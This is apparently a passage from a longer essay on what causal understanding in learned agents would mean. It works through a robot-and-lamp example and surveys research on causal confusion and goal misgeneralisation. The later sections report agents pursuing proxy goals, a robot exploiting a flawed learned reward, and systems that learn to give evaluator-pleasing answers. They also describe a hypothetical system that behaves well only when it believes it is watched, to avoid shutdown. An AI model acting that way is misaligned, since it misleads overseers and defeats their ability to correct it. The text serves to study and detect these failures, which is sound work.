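# What it would mean for a learned agent to have causal understanding of its task

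## What does it mean to understand what causes what?

Causal understanding means knowing what causes what. For example, a person who understands what causes storms knows that falling air pressure brings them and that tapping the barometer does not. People attribute such understanding to scientists, children and some animals, and now also to learned agents. These are systems trained to choose actions, such as a robot controller or a language model that uses software tools. An engineer may say that a robot understands that a button opens a door, and a critic may reply that the robot has only picked up a correlation in its training data. Neither has said what observation would settle the disagreement.

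The interventionist account of causation, which owes most to the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, can make such remarks testable. It holds that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y, though much depends on what "in the right way" means. An agent that understands a causal relation should then be able to show, in words or in action, what would follow from such a change.

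### Interventions

Low atmospheric pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings a storm, so the reading and the storm are correlated although neither causes the other. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, Woodward considers an experimenter who tests whether the reading causes the storm by changing the pressure to change the reading. The storm would change too, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the reading causes it. A better experiment sets the needle by hand to positions chosen by a randomising device that is independent of the pressure. The correlation between reading and storm then disappears.

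Setting the needle in this second way is an intervention. An intervention on X with respect to Y is a change in X of such a kind that any change in Y can come about only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a stricter version, due to Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, as four conditions on whatever does the changing, here called I:

- I alone fixes the value of X, so that the usual causes of X no longer influence it.
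- I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition if the mere act of handing out pills makes patients recover.
- No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets the needle to match it breaks this one.
- I leaves alone all the causes of Y that do not lie on the path from I through X to Y.

None of these conditions refers to people. A natural event can meet them, while the experimenter who matches the needle to the pressure acts deliberately and still fails to meet them. This experimenter is also a problem for Peter Menzies and Huw Price, who had earlier defined causes as effective means by which a free agent could bring something about, because the experimenter's choice may be free. The intervention also doesn't have to be one that anyone can carry out. Woodward counts an intervention as possible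 as long as we can use well-grounded theory to work out what would follow, so his account can cover the moon's pull on the tides.

Woodward uses interventions to define two senses of "cause". X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. A direct cause may not be a total cause. For example, birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. Let *a* be the direct effect of pills on thrombosis, *b* their effect on pregnancy (a negative number) and *c* the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis. In a linear model the total effect is *a* + *bc*. If *a* equals −*bc*, the total effect is zero, and no intervention on the pills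 alone would change the rate of thrombosis. The pills are still a direct cause, because taking them would change the risk among women whom a separate intervention keeps from becoming pregnant.

### Causal models and the robot at the door

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct cause as an arrow. A causal model adds a rule, or a probability, for the value of each variable given its direct causes. In Pearl's notation, every variable obeys an equation Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ), where Paᵢ stands for its direct causes in the graph (its "parents") and Uᵢ for the influence of everything the model leaves out. Pearl treats each equation as a mechanism that one could disrupt without disturbing the others. He therefore models an intervention that sets X to the value x, written do(X = x), by replacing the equation for X with X = x and keeping all the other equations. On the graph, this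 deletes every arrow into X.

In a simple example, a robot stands at a powered door. The power is on in 60% of episodes, and a lamp beside the door correctly shows the state of the power 95% of the time. The robot can press a button, which opens the door if the power is on. It receives a reward of +1 for pressing when the power is on, −1 for pressing when it is off, and 0 for not pressing. The robot sees the lamp but cannot observe the power directly. Its policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions, determines whether it presses. The causal graph has arrows from power to lamp, from lamp to button (the policy itself), and from both power and button to door.

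Suppose the robot sees the lamp lit. The lamp is lit either because the power is on and the lamp is right, or because the power is off and the lamp is wrong:

P(lamp lit) = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59

P(power on | lamp lit) = 0.57 / 0.59 ≈ 0.97

Now suppose that a technician connects the lamp to a battery and lights it, without regard to the power. The arrow from power to lamp is gone, so the lamp carries no news about the power, whose probability stays where it was:

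P(power on | do(lamp lit)) = 0.60

The difference between 0.97 and 0.60 comes from the difference between observing a variable and setting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when two effects share a common cause, observing one changes the probability of the other, but setting the first does not.

In training, a policy of pressing only when the lamp is lit earns an average of 0.57 − 0.02 = 0.55 per episode, compared with 0.20 for always pressing and 0.60 for a robot that could see the power itself. The lamp is a correlate, a variable that is associated with success in training but does not cause it. A policy that relies on a correlate instead of a cause takes a shortcut.

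If the robot presses the button whenever the lamp is lit, the lamp is a total cause of the door's opening, because lighting it makes the robot press. But the lamp is not a direct cause, because it affects the door only through the robot's own habit. If the button is held fixed, lighting the lamp makes no difference to the door.

Recorded episodes of lamp and power alone would not reveal any of this. Suppose that in a second building the lamp is a master switch. Somebody lights it in 59% of episodes, and lighting it brings the power on with probability 0.97. If the lamp stays dark, the power comes on with probability 0.07. (This is 0.03/0.41, the share of dark-lamp episodes in the first building in which the power is on.) Every combination of lamp and power is exactly as frequent in the second building as in the first. Yet when someone lights the lamp by hand, the power is on in 60% of episodes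 in the first building and 97% in the second. Woodward makes the same point with three variables. A common cause X ← Y → Z and a chain X → Y → Z imply the same correlations and independences, but intervening on X or on Y would have different effects in the two structures. He adds that such correlations are still evidence. With enough variables and some background assumptions, they can rule out many causal structures, though sometimes more than one remains.

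Pearl arranges questions about a system into a causal hierarchy of three kinds. The lowest kind is about which things occur together, such as how probable it is that the power is on, given that the lamp is lit. The next kind is about interventions, such as how probable it is that the power is on if someone lights the lamp. The highest kind is about what would have happened otherwise in a particular case. For example, if the lamp was lit in the last episode, how probable is it that the power would have been on had someone forced the lamp dark? The answer is about 0.97, because the lit lamp is evidence that the power was on, and forcing the lamp dark would not have changed the power. In a new episode where someone forces the lamp dark, the probability that the power is on is 0.60. As the two buildings show, answers to the lowest kind of question do not in general determine answers to the higher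 kinds. Similarly, knowing the effects of all interventions may not determine what would have happened in a particular episode, because that depends on how the circumstances of the episode would have carried over.

### Two objections: connecting processes and circularity

Some philosophers reject this approach because they think causation doesn't depend on what would have happened in some other situation. On a causal process theory, such as Wesley Salmon's, c causes e if a continuous process in space and time runs from one to the other and carries a conserved quantity such as energy or momentum. The standard example is one billiard ball striking another.

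Woodward replies with cases of double prevention, in which A prevents B, and B would have prevented C. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a protein normally blocks production of the enzyme that digests lactose. When lactose is present, it interferes with this protein, and production starts. Production therefore depends on lactose, and a biologist can switch it on by adding some. But no energy or force passes from the lactose to the enzyme, so a process theorist has to deny that lactose is a cause, while biologists treat it as one. The exit buttons on many doors work in a similar way. Pressing the button cuts the current to an electromagnet that was holding the door shut. Nothing passes from the button to the door, yet it would be odd to deny that pressing the button causes the door to open.

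Woodward also argues that even when a process connects cause and effect, describing that process explains too little. Suppose a cue stick dusted with blue chalk strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into a pocket. Momentum and some of the chalk pass from the stick to the cue ball and then to the eight ball. Someone could follow this process and still not know that the angle of the stroke matters and the chalk does not. To know that, they must know what would change under which interventions, and a player needs this knowledge to sink the next ball.

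For Woodward, describing the mechanism between C and E means giving more dependence relations, from C to the steps in between and from those steps to E. This explains how people can learn from repeated trials that C causes E without knowing the mechanism. Philosophers of mechanisms disagree about which notion is more basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), Stuart Glennan holds that mechanism is more basic and that X causes Y when a mechanism connects them, whereas Carl Craver borrows from Woodward's account of causation. The argument from biological practice seems strong only as evidence of how scientists speak, and Woodward himself wanted more systematic experiments on whether ordinary people count double prevention as causation. The disagreement matters less for judging a robot, because a robot has to get the outcomes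 of its actions right, and that is a matter of dependence whichever notion is more basic.

A more technical objection is that the account seems circular, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause and the four conditions above use causal terms. Woodward concedes that the account does not reduce causal facts to non-causal ones, but he denies that the circle is vicious. To check whether something counts as an intervention on X with respect to Y, one needs to know how it acts on X and whether it affects Y by a route that bypasses X, but not whether X causes Y, which is the question at issue. Pearl's definition is more exposed to the objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because it requires the intervention to leave every other mechanism intact, including any that leads from X to Y.

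Woodward also replies that his account can't be empty, because it contradicts its rivals. It counts the gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of the plant's death, while a process theory does not. This won't satisfy anyone who wants causation defined in non-causal terms. But a person testing a robot doesn't need such a definition, because they can know exactly how a technician rewired the lamp before finding out whether the rewiring affects the robot's success.

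### What understanding adds to knowing the cause

To say that X causes Y is to say only that some intervention on X would change Y. It leaves open which intervention, how much Y would change, and in what circumstances. Woodward takes the fuller content of a causal claim to be a set of answers to such questions. On his view, an explanation is good to the extent that it answers what-if questions about how an outcome would differ if some variable had a different value. An explanation of why the door opened should therefore cover what would have happened with the power off, with the button left alone, and with the lamp dark.

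On the traditional view, which Grimm describes in *Understanding as knowledge of causes* before turning to its recent critics, someone who knows that an eclipse occurred needs only to learn its causes to understand why it occurred. The critics point to cases in which knowing the cause does not seem to be enough. A child who hears from a parent that faulty wiring burned the house down knows the cause but cannot explain how wiring starts a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports a similar case from Bradford Skow, in which someone knows that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid but still does not understand why it turned red.

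Philosophers usually call the missing element grasp, and they disagree about what it is. Stephen Grimm compares the object of understanding to a map of causes whose values can change. Grasping the map requires being able to work out how changing one value would or would not alter the others. Alison Hills speaks of cognitive control. Someone may accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the needy. In Hills's view, they do not yet understand why it is right unless they can also draw further conclusions from that connection. For Henk de Regt, a theory is intelligible to scientists to the degree that they can use it. He also separates understanding from the feeling of understanding, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter or a bicycle works but are badly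 wrong, so a person's confidence in an explanation is poor evidence that the explanation is good.

*Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) gives a different account. On what Strevens calls the simple view, understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it, and grasping a property means being able to recognise instances of it. One of his examples is a physics student who has to explain why a block slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, the slope pushes on it at right angles to the slope's surface, and the two forces add up to a force along the slope. The student has learned by rote to draw the arrow for the slope's push, and draws it correctly in every exam question about slopes. The student may even be said to know the explanation, but does not see why the arrow belongs there. Students at this stage tend to leave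 out or misplace such forces when the system is less familiar.

Sceptics include Kareem Khalifa, who holds that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation and that the abilities involved are nothing special. Emily Sullivan argues that knowledge itself already takes ability. A person knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have judged differently had it been green. Grimm objects to setting the bar as high as the litmus case suggests, since a cook understands why their eyes are watering (they are chopping onions) without knowing the chemistry.

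Much of this disagreement softens if understanding comes in degrees. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) gives the example of a child who can say that the sun's gravity keeps the earth in orbit. The child would get credit for understanding in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar, where the standard is higher. The child, the cook and the physicist differ in how many what-if questions they can answer, and we can try to measure that number for a learned agent. Whether understanding also involves a special mental act of grasping is harder to test, and a claim about a robot's understanding doesn't have to include one.

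### Understanding in machines

Most of these accounts were designed for human beings. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) adapt them to artificial systems in *Machine understanding*. They treat understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, and start by asking that both be specified. "The model" may mean a general type of network, one trained network, a trained network with tools and prompts, or a network together with its human user. A robot with an external power meter is a different S from the same robot without one.

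They then distinguish two kinds of account. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside, such as a representation that preserves the structure of what it represents, while on an ability-based account it consists in what the system can do. Either may also set requirements for the system's history (whether its representations have the right causal connection to the things they are about) or for subjective experience.

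Two invented programs show why the choice of account matters. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. An ability-based theorist who uses the test score as the measure of understanding has to rank LOOK-UP higher. A model-based theorist ranks EQUATION higher because it represents how distance depends on time. They could agree on every fact about the programs and still disagree, because the first theorist equates understanding with the score, while the second treats the score as evidence for something else. An ability-based theorist can also favour EQUATION by testing a time that is not in the table. Chen and colleagues do not choose between the accounts. They advise stating which one is in use, then narrowing the claim to fit the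 evidence.

Their framework covers understanding of any kind. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) has a short passage on causal understanding in particular. Freeborn says that an agent systematically understands a property of a target if the agent contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model's terms to the target, and the agent can use the model to derive predictions about the property. The agent is the whole deployed pipeline, including sensors and decoding rules. Information that a researcher later extracts with a separate tool may be evidence about the model, but it is part of the agent's competence only if the deployed system uses it.

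These conditions are deliberately weak, as the robot at the door shows. A robot that has learned "lamp lit, so power on" has a compact model, uses it to track the power, and predicts correctly in 95% of ordinary episodes without having memorised them. Freeborn does require predictions to survive changes that ought not to matter, but which changes those are depends on the assessor's purposes, and an assessor who never thinks of rewiring the lamp will find nothing wrong. In Freeborn's sketch of causal understanding, the model must also represent P(p | do(X = x)), what happens to the property p when something sets X, and not merely P(p | X = x). The robot's model must therefore yield 0.60 for a lamp that someone has lit by hand. Freeborn leaves this idea for further work and does not say which interventions the model has to cover or how accurate it has to be.

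### What a complete claim has to state

The claim that a robot understands what opens the door may concern any of four things. It may be about what the robot does, such as whether its choices remain good when someone tampers with the lamp. If the robot has language, the claim may be about what it can answer, such as whether it says no when asked if covering the lamp would cut the power. It may be about what the robot can explain, which takes more than a correct yes or no because an explanation has to identify the power as relevant and the lamp as irrelevant. Or it may be about what the robot represents, for instance whether some internal state stands for the power as distinct from the lamp and affects whether the robot presses.

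An agent can have one of these four without another. A robot without language may act well but be unable to answer any questions. A language model may explain the wiring correctly while the policy that moves the arm follows the lamp, much as the physics student can state the law and still put the force in the wrong place. An internal state may match the power without influencing the arm. Chen and colleagues note that many people would refuse to call that understanding, just as they would hesitate over a person whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it. Evidence for one of the four is therefore at best indirect evidence for another.

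Once we know which of them is at stake, we need to specify five more details under the interventionist account. The table gives these details for a claim about what the robot does.

| Part of the claim | Example for the robot at the door |
|---|---|
| Variables | Power, lamp, button, door |
| Interventions | Someone lights or darkens the lamp in the robot's view; someone cuts or restores the power |
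| Range | Rooms where the power, left alone, is on in more than half of episodes; lamps of any colour |
| Level of description | Power as on or off, not as a voltage; pressing as one action, not as a series of joint movements |
| Tolerated error | The robot takes the worse of its two options, given what it can observe, in at most 5% of episodes |

Leaving out any line can make a true claim false or impossible to check. A robot that only follows the lamp copes well when someone cuts the power, because the lamp nearly always goes dark too. It fails when someone darkens the lamp and leaves the power on. So whether this robot "copes with interventions" depends on which variable is changed. The range states where the relation has to keep holding, and the level of description states how coarse or fine the variables are. Unless the claim also states how much error is allowed, either one mistake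 would refute it or no number of mistakes would.

Someone who denies that the robot has causal understanding needs to give the same details. The objection "it has only learned a correlation" is specific when the critic names an intervention within the stated range, such as darkening the lamp by hand, after which the robot chooses badly more often than the claim of understanding allows.

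## Which interventions tell a grasp of causes from reliance on a correlate?

An intervention can show that the robot at the door has only learned a correlation if it separates the cause from the correlate, so that a robot relying on one would act differently from a robot relying on the other. Many interventions are useless for this because both robots would respond in nearly the same way.

### Two robots at the door

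One robot, the lamp-follower, presses the button whenever the lamp is lit. Another, the power-reader, uses a meter to detect the power directly and presses the button whenever the power is on. The door and the rewards are as before. The power is on in 60% of episodes, and the lamp is right in 95% of all episodes. The table gives the average reward per episode for each of these robots and for a robot that always presses. Nobody tells the robots about the interventions.

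| Condition | Lamp-follower | Power-reader | Always presses | Episodes in which lamp and power disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 5% |
| do(lamp dark) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 60% |
| do(lamp lit) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 40% |
| do(power off) | −0.05 | 0 | −1 | 5% |

When the lamp is stuck on, for example, the lamp-follower presses every time and earns 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. When the power is cut, the lamp still lights by mistake in 5% of episodes, and the lamp-follower loses a point each time.

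Whenever lamp and power disagree, the lamp-follower scores exactly one point less than the power-reader. It either loses a point by pressing with the power off or misses one by not pressing with the power on. The average gap between their scores per episode therefore equals the share of episodes in which lamp and power disagree. Cutting the power leaves that share at 5%, because the lamp still responds to the power as before. Setting the lamp raises it to 40% or 60%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the lamp-follower make at least one mistake, a tester needs 59 episodes with the power cut, but only four with the lamp forced dark.

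So an intervention on the true cause barely separates the two robots, but it can expose a policy that ignores both the cause and the correlate. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) calls a policy robust if its actions have the same distribution under do(S = s, T = t) and do(S = s, T = t′), where S stands for the causes that ought to matter and T for everything else. The paper points out that a policy which always takes the same action meets this definition and is worthless. The robot that always presses earns 0.20 whatever anyone does to the lamp, and cutting the power exposes it at once because it keeps pressing. A tester therefore needs to see that the robot's choice stays the same when only the correlate changes and changes when only the cause does.

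### Choosing the intervention

Forcing the lamp dark is a hard intervention, because it fixes the lamp's state and removes the influence of the power. A soft intervention, which *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) also lists as "mechanism change", alters how a variable responds to its causes but leaves the arrows in place. For example, an ageing bulb might match the power in only 70% of episodes. If r is the share of episodes in which the lamp is right, the lamp-follower earns 0.6r − 0.4(1 − r) = r − 0.4, or 0.30 with the ageing bulb. According to *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021), soft interventions help to reveal the graph but are less useful for measuring one variable's effect on another, because the old causes still act on the altered variable.

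A local intervention replaces a variable's value with one computed from that value alone. Suppose a technician rewires the lamp to show the opposite of what it would have shown. Then r is 0.05 and the lamp-follower earns −0.35, its worst result so far.

A tester can change the lamp itself or edit the camera image so that the lamp looks lit. At this door the two have the same effect, since only the robot responds to the lamp. In the second building, where the lamp is a master switch, lighting it raises the probability that the power is on to 0.97, while editing the image leaves that probability at 0.60. Image edits can show what a policy responds to, but not what a change in the world would cause. They may also break the robot's vision. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) turned an agent's view of a simulated landscape upside down, and the agent got stuck near the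 top of the map. Such a failure reveals little about which variables the agent had been using.

It also matters whether the agent knows about the change. A robot without a meter can do no better than follow the lamp, even if it has a perfect causal model of the door. If somebody secretly disconnects the lamp, this robot will fail too, even though it understands the causes correctly. The fairer test is to tell the robot that the lamp has new wiring and see whether it stops relying on the lamp. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) similarly separates interventions that come before an agent selects its policy from those that come after, and lets agents adapt only to the former. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to several agents, each of which sees only some of the interventions.

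Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a weather-reporting system that learns that its wind gauge has jammed and now always reads "no wind". A capable system stops repeating the reading and answers questions about wind from the other measurements, or from how often the wind usually blows. The paper follows Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in defining an agent as a map from each change in the environment to a policy, so the definition assumes that the agent learns of the change.

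Some announcements make better tests than others. A robot told that the lamp is stuck on should press every time, but the lamp-follower does that anyway, so this announcement doesn't distinguish them. A robot told that the lamp is stuck off should also press every time and earn 0.20, while the lamp-follower earns nothing. Announcing that the lamp is reversed produces the largest gap, because a robot that uses the announcement can press when the lamp is dark and earn 0.55, while the lamp-follower earns −0.35. If the robot fails, the tester still has to check whether it understood the announcement, perhaps by telling it about some unrelated change and seeing whether it adjusts.

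Interventions that change several variables at once often don't show which one a robot relies on. Cutting the mains to the whole building turns off the power and the lamp together, so both robots correctly stay still. If a robot fails after being moved to a new building with a different lamp, button and floor, any of those differences could be the cause. Woodward's test for a direct cause avoids this problem by holding the other variables fixed with separate interventions.

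A tester can shift the distribution of episodes without intervening, for example by keeping only the recorded episodes in which the lamp was lit. The power was on in 97% of those, so the lamp-follower averages 0.93 and the power-reader 0.97. When a technician lights the lamp instead, they average 0.20 and 0.60. The lamp is lit in every episode of both tests, but selection preserves the correlation between lamp and power that the technician breaks. The tester can still distinguish the two agents by selecting the 5% of ordinary episodes where lamp and power disagreed. There, the lamp-follower averages −0.40 and the power-reader 0.60. This only works if the training conditions include such exceptions and someone has recorded the power.

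### Causal confusion in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a policy learns to predict what an expert did in recorded demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the best-known example of a shortcut in this setting. A network learning to drive from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, learns to brake when the indicator is on. An identical network trained with the dashboard hidden learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

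The brake light is an effect of braking, but a learner may rely on it because it predicts braking well. Suppose that in 100 frames of video the expert brakes from frame 41 to frame 50, and the light lags one frame behind. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then right in 98 frames. It is wrong only at frame 41, when the expert starts to brake, and at frame 51, when the expert has stopped braking. A car that follows this rule never brakes, because its light comes on only after it brakes.

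De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained two policies with the same network and the same demonstrations, but gave one of them the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this input was a small number drawn on the screen. Both policies predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly, and in Pong the policy with the extra input predicted them better. But when the policies acted for themselves, the one with the extra input earned less reward or needed far more demonstrations to catch up. De Haan and colleagues treat worse performance with more information as the symptom of causal confusion.

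The same pattern appeared in earlier driving experiments by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When driving, however, it covered about half the distance, 144.92 against 268.95, and had nearly twice as many collisions, 6.49 against 3.38. This is good evidence of a shortcut but not a clean test, since a record of past positions contains many variables. A clean test would set the brake light by hand and check whether the light causes the expert to brake and whether it causes the network to brake. If it causes only one of them to brake, the network is confused.

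Their remedy also uses interventions. They train a network to imitate the expert under each of the 2ⁿ hypotheses about which of the n inputs matter. They then either run the resulting policies and compare their rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. In two of the control tasks, tens of episodes were enough to find the right inputs. The method works less well when each input mixes several factors, as the pixels of an image do.

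Later work studied more realistic versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that learn to repeat the previous action, which they can infer from successive observations even when it isn't displayed. In 2025, Banayeeanzade and colleagues still found causal confusion in Atari games and a driving simulator. They recorded where human experts looked while playing and driving, and trained the network to attend to the same places. This method's improvement over plain imitation was 179% larger than the next best method's in the games and 76% larger in the simulator. It assumes that experts don't look at irrelevant things, which the researchers admit isn't always true.

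In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one arm to the other. Six other cubes nearby played no part in the task. When the researchers removed them, performance dropped drastically. Since none of the six should have mattered, the drop shows that the robot had learned a shortcut, though removing them all at once does not identify which cube mattered.

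### Goal misgeneralisation

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for what it achieves, can produce causal confusion even though the agent acts for itself and experiences the results. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The problem shrank greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

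Moving the coin shows that the agent was not pursuing it, but not what the agent was pursuing instead. The level ended at a wall, so the agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested these two possibilities by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values at the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. The agent's movements and its reward estimates therefore relied on different correlates.

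In another experiment, an agent was trained with a reward for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so this choice is a mistake only if the designers intended it to seek lines.

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task. Their main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it and received repeated penalties, doing far worse than an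 agent that moved at random. It could observe its own rewards, so it had evidence that the partner was unreliable.

A shift of this kind can arise without a tester introducing it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples in a world with monsters, where picking up shields gave protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Shah and colleagues also prompted a language model with ten dialogues about sums containing two unknown quantities. Given a sum with no unknowns, 6 + 2, the model generated a question about the value of 6 before answering.

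A few exceptions in training may not be enough to rule out a proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies training levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy. Suppose that such levels make up a share α of training and that rewards run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it may stop at this one when α is no larger than ε. The lamp-follower, for example, falls only 0.05 short of the power-reader in training. In two of the paper's three maze games, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the true goal, while in the third 1% was enough.

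The theorem doesn't determine which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new environments. A single score for each object correctly predicted the preferred one in 89.73% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. Langosco's agent had preferred colour, so a tester can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will prefer.

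Other recent work has looked for shortcuts by making tasks easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had learned. The agents' scores fell sharply, while human players coped. Greater difficulty can hardly explain this drop. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that solved every maze in which it had to fetch a key to unlock a door. A key with no use in the task still influenced its behaviour, possibly because keys usually help players progress in games.

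### Rewards learned from preferences

In CoinRun the reward was correct. Often no one can write down a correct reward, so developers train a separate model to estimate it from people's choices between pairs of attempts. If the model gives attempts A and B total rewards r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer B with probability exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)). Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the recorded choices, and an agent then learns to maximise the estimated reward.

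In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this method on three simulated robot tasks with 52,326 comparisons. They generated the preferences from a known true reward, which let them check the results.

| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
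|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth. In nearly all the recorded attempts the spoon was in front of the face, where the distance and the signed difference in position rise and fall together. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference, which keeps shrinking after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Under the learned reward, this behaviour scored 277, compared with 124 for a robot trained on the true reward. The fault was therefore in the reward model, not in how well the robot had learned to maximise it.

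Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reveal it, because those comparisons came from the same kinds of attempts as the training data. It showed up when the robot searched for whatever the model scored highest and reached situations where the signed difference and the distance disagree. Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of joint angles and speeds the researchers removed from the model's input.

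Friedl and colleagues extended the worry in 2026 to systems that answer questions and learn from an evaluator's feedback. They proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes the system can learn to predict, every system that performs as well as possible will give the answers the evaluator would approve rather than its own best guesses. Even flawless feedback in training does not rule out such a system if the evaluator would make mistakes in other conditions.

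### Knowing the environment and knowing the goal

Judged by what it could do, the CoinRun agent understood a good deal about its world, including when to jump and what would kill it. It was wrong about which variable made the task succeed. Langosco and colleagues describe capability as roughly a grasp of how the environment works, and the goal as a grasp of the reward.

This can happen in two ways, which behaviour alone may not separate. An agent may be mistaken about what brings the reward, in which case one arrow in its causal model is wrong. Or its causal model may be entirely right while it pursues something else. Suppose two robots both know how the door works, but one seeks an open door and the other seeks the hum of the motor that opens it. In training, the open door and the hum always occur together. If a technician disconnects the motor from the door, both robots correctly predict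 that pressing the button will start the motor and leave the door shut, but only the robot that seeks the hum presses it. The tests with the lamp would not have revealed this difference, because they separate the power from a sign of the power, not the open door from a sign of success.

Friedl and colleagues formalize this by calling a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training condition. They prove that, in such an environment, a method that could produce any agent that does well in training could produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The lemma follows almost directly from the definitions, and real training methods favor some of these agents over others, as Brown and Young's regularities suggest. Still, the lemma shows that doing well in training doesn't by itself establish which goal an agent has. Friedl and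 colleagues note that Richens and Everitt's theorem can't settle this either, because it takes the agent's goal as given.

This matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, because skill makes a wrong goal more harmful. An incompetent agent may cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about outcomes that a random agent would never reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the ways models become misaligned, and uses the coin as its example.

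One response is to search for the distinguishing situations automatically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose training levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best possible policy. An agent that pursues a proxy instead of the true goal has high regret exactly where the two disagree, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. With its most flexible adversary and an exact measure of regret, the method worked even when distinguishing levels were as rare as one in 100,000. It worked less well when it had to estimate regret from experience. It also needs a correct reward in the distinguishing levels, and it fails if the adversary cannot find or create them.

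Shah and colleagues describe a harder, hypothetical case. A system has an undesired goal and knows that its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves, so throughout training it acts just like a system with the intended goal. Its good behaviour is correlated with its belief that someone is watching. To find out whether the behaviour depends on that belief, a tester would have to change the belief and nothing else, whereas announcing the test would reinforce it.

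## Over what range of changes must the agent's grasp hold?

A robot that ignores the lamp and reads the power directly may still fail when the supply voltage drops or the weather turns cold. Whether that failure counts against its understanding depends on the range of changes that the claim of understanding covers.

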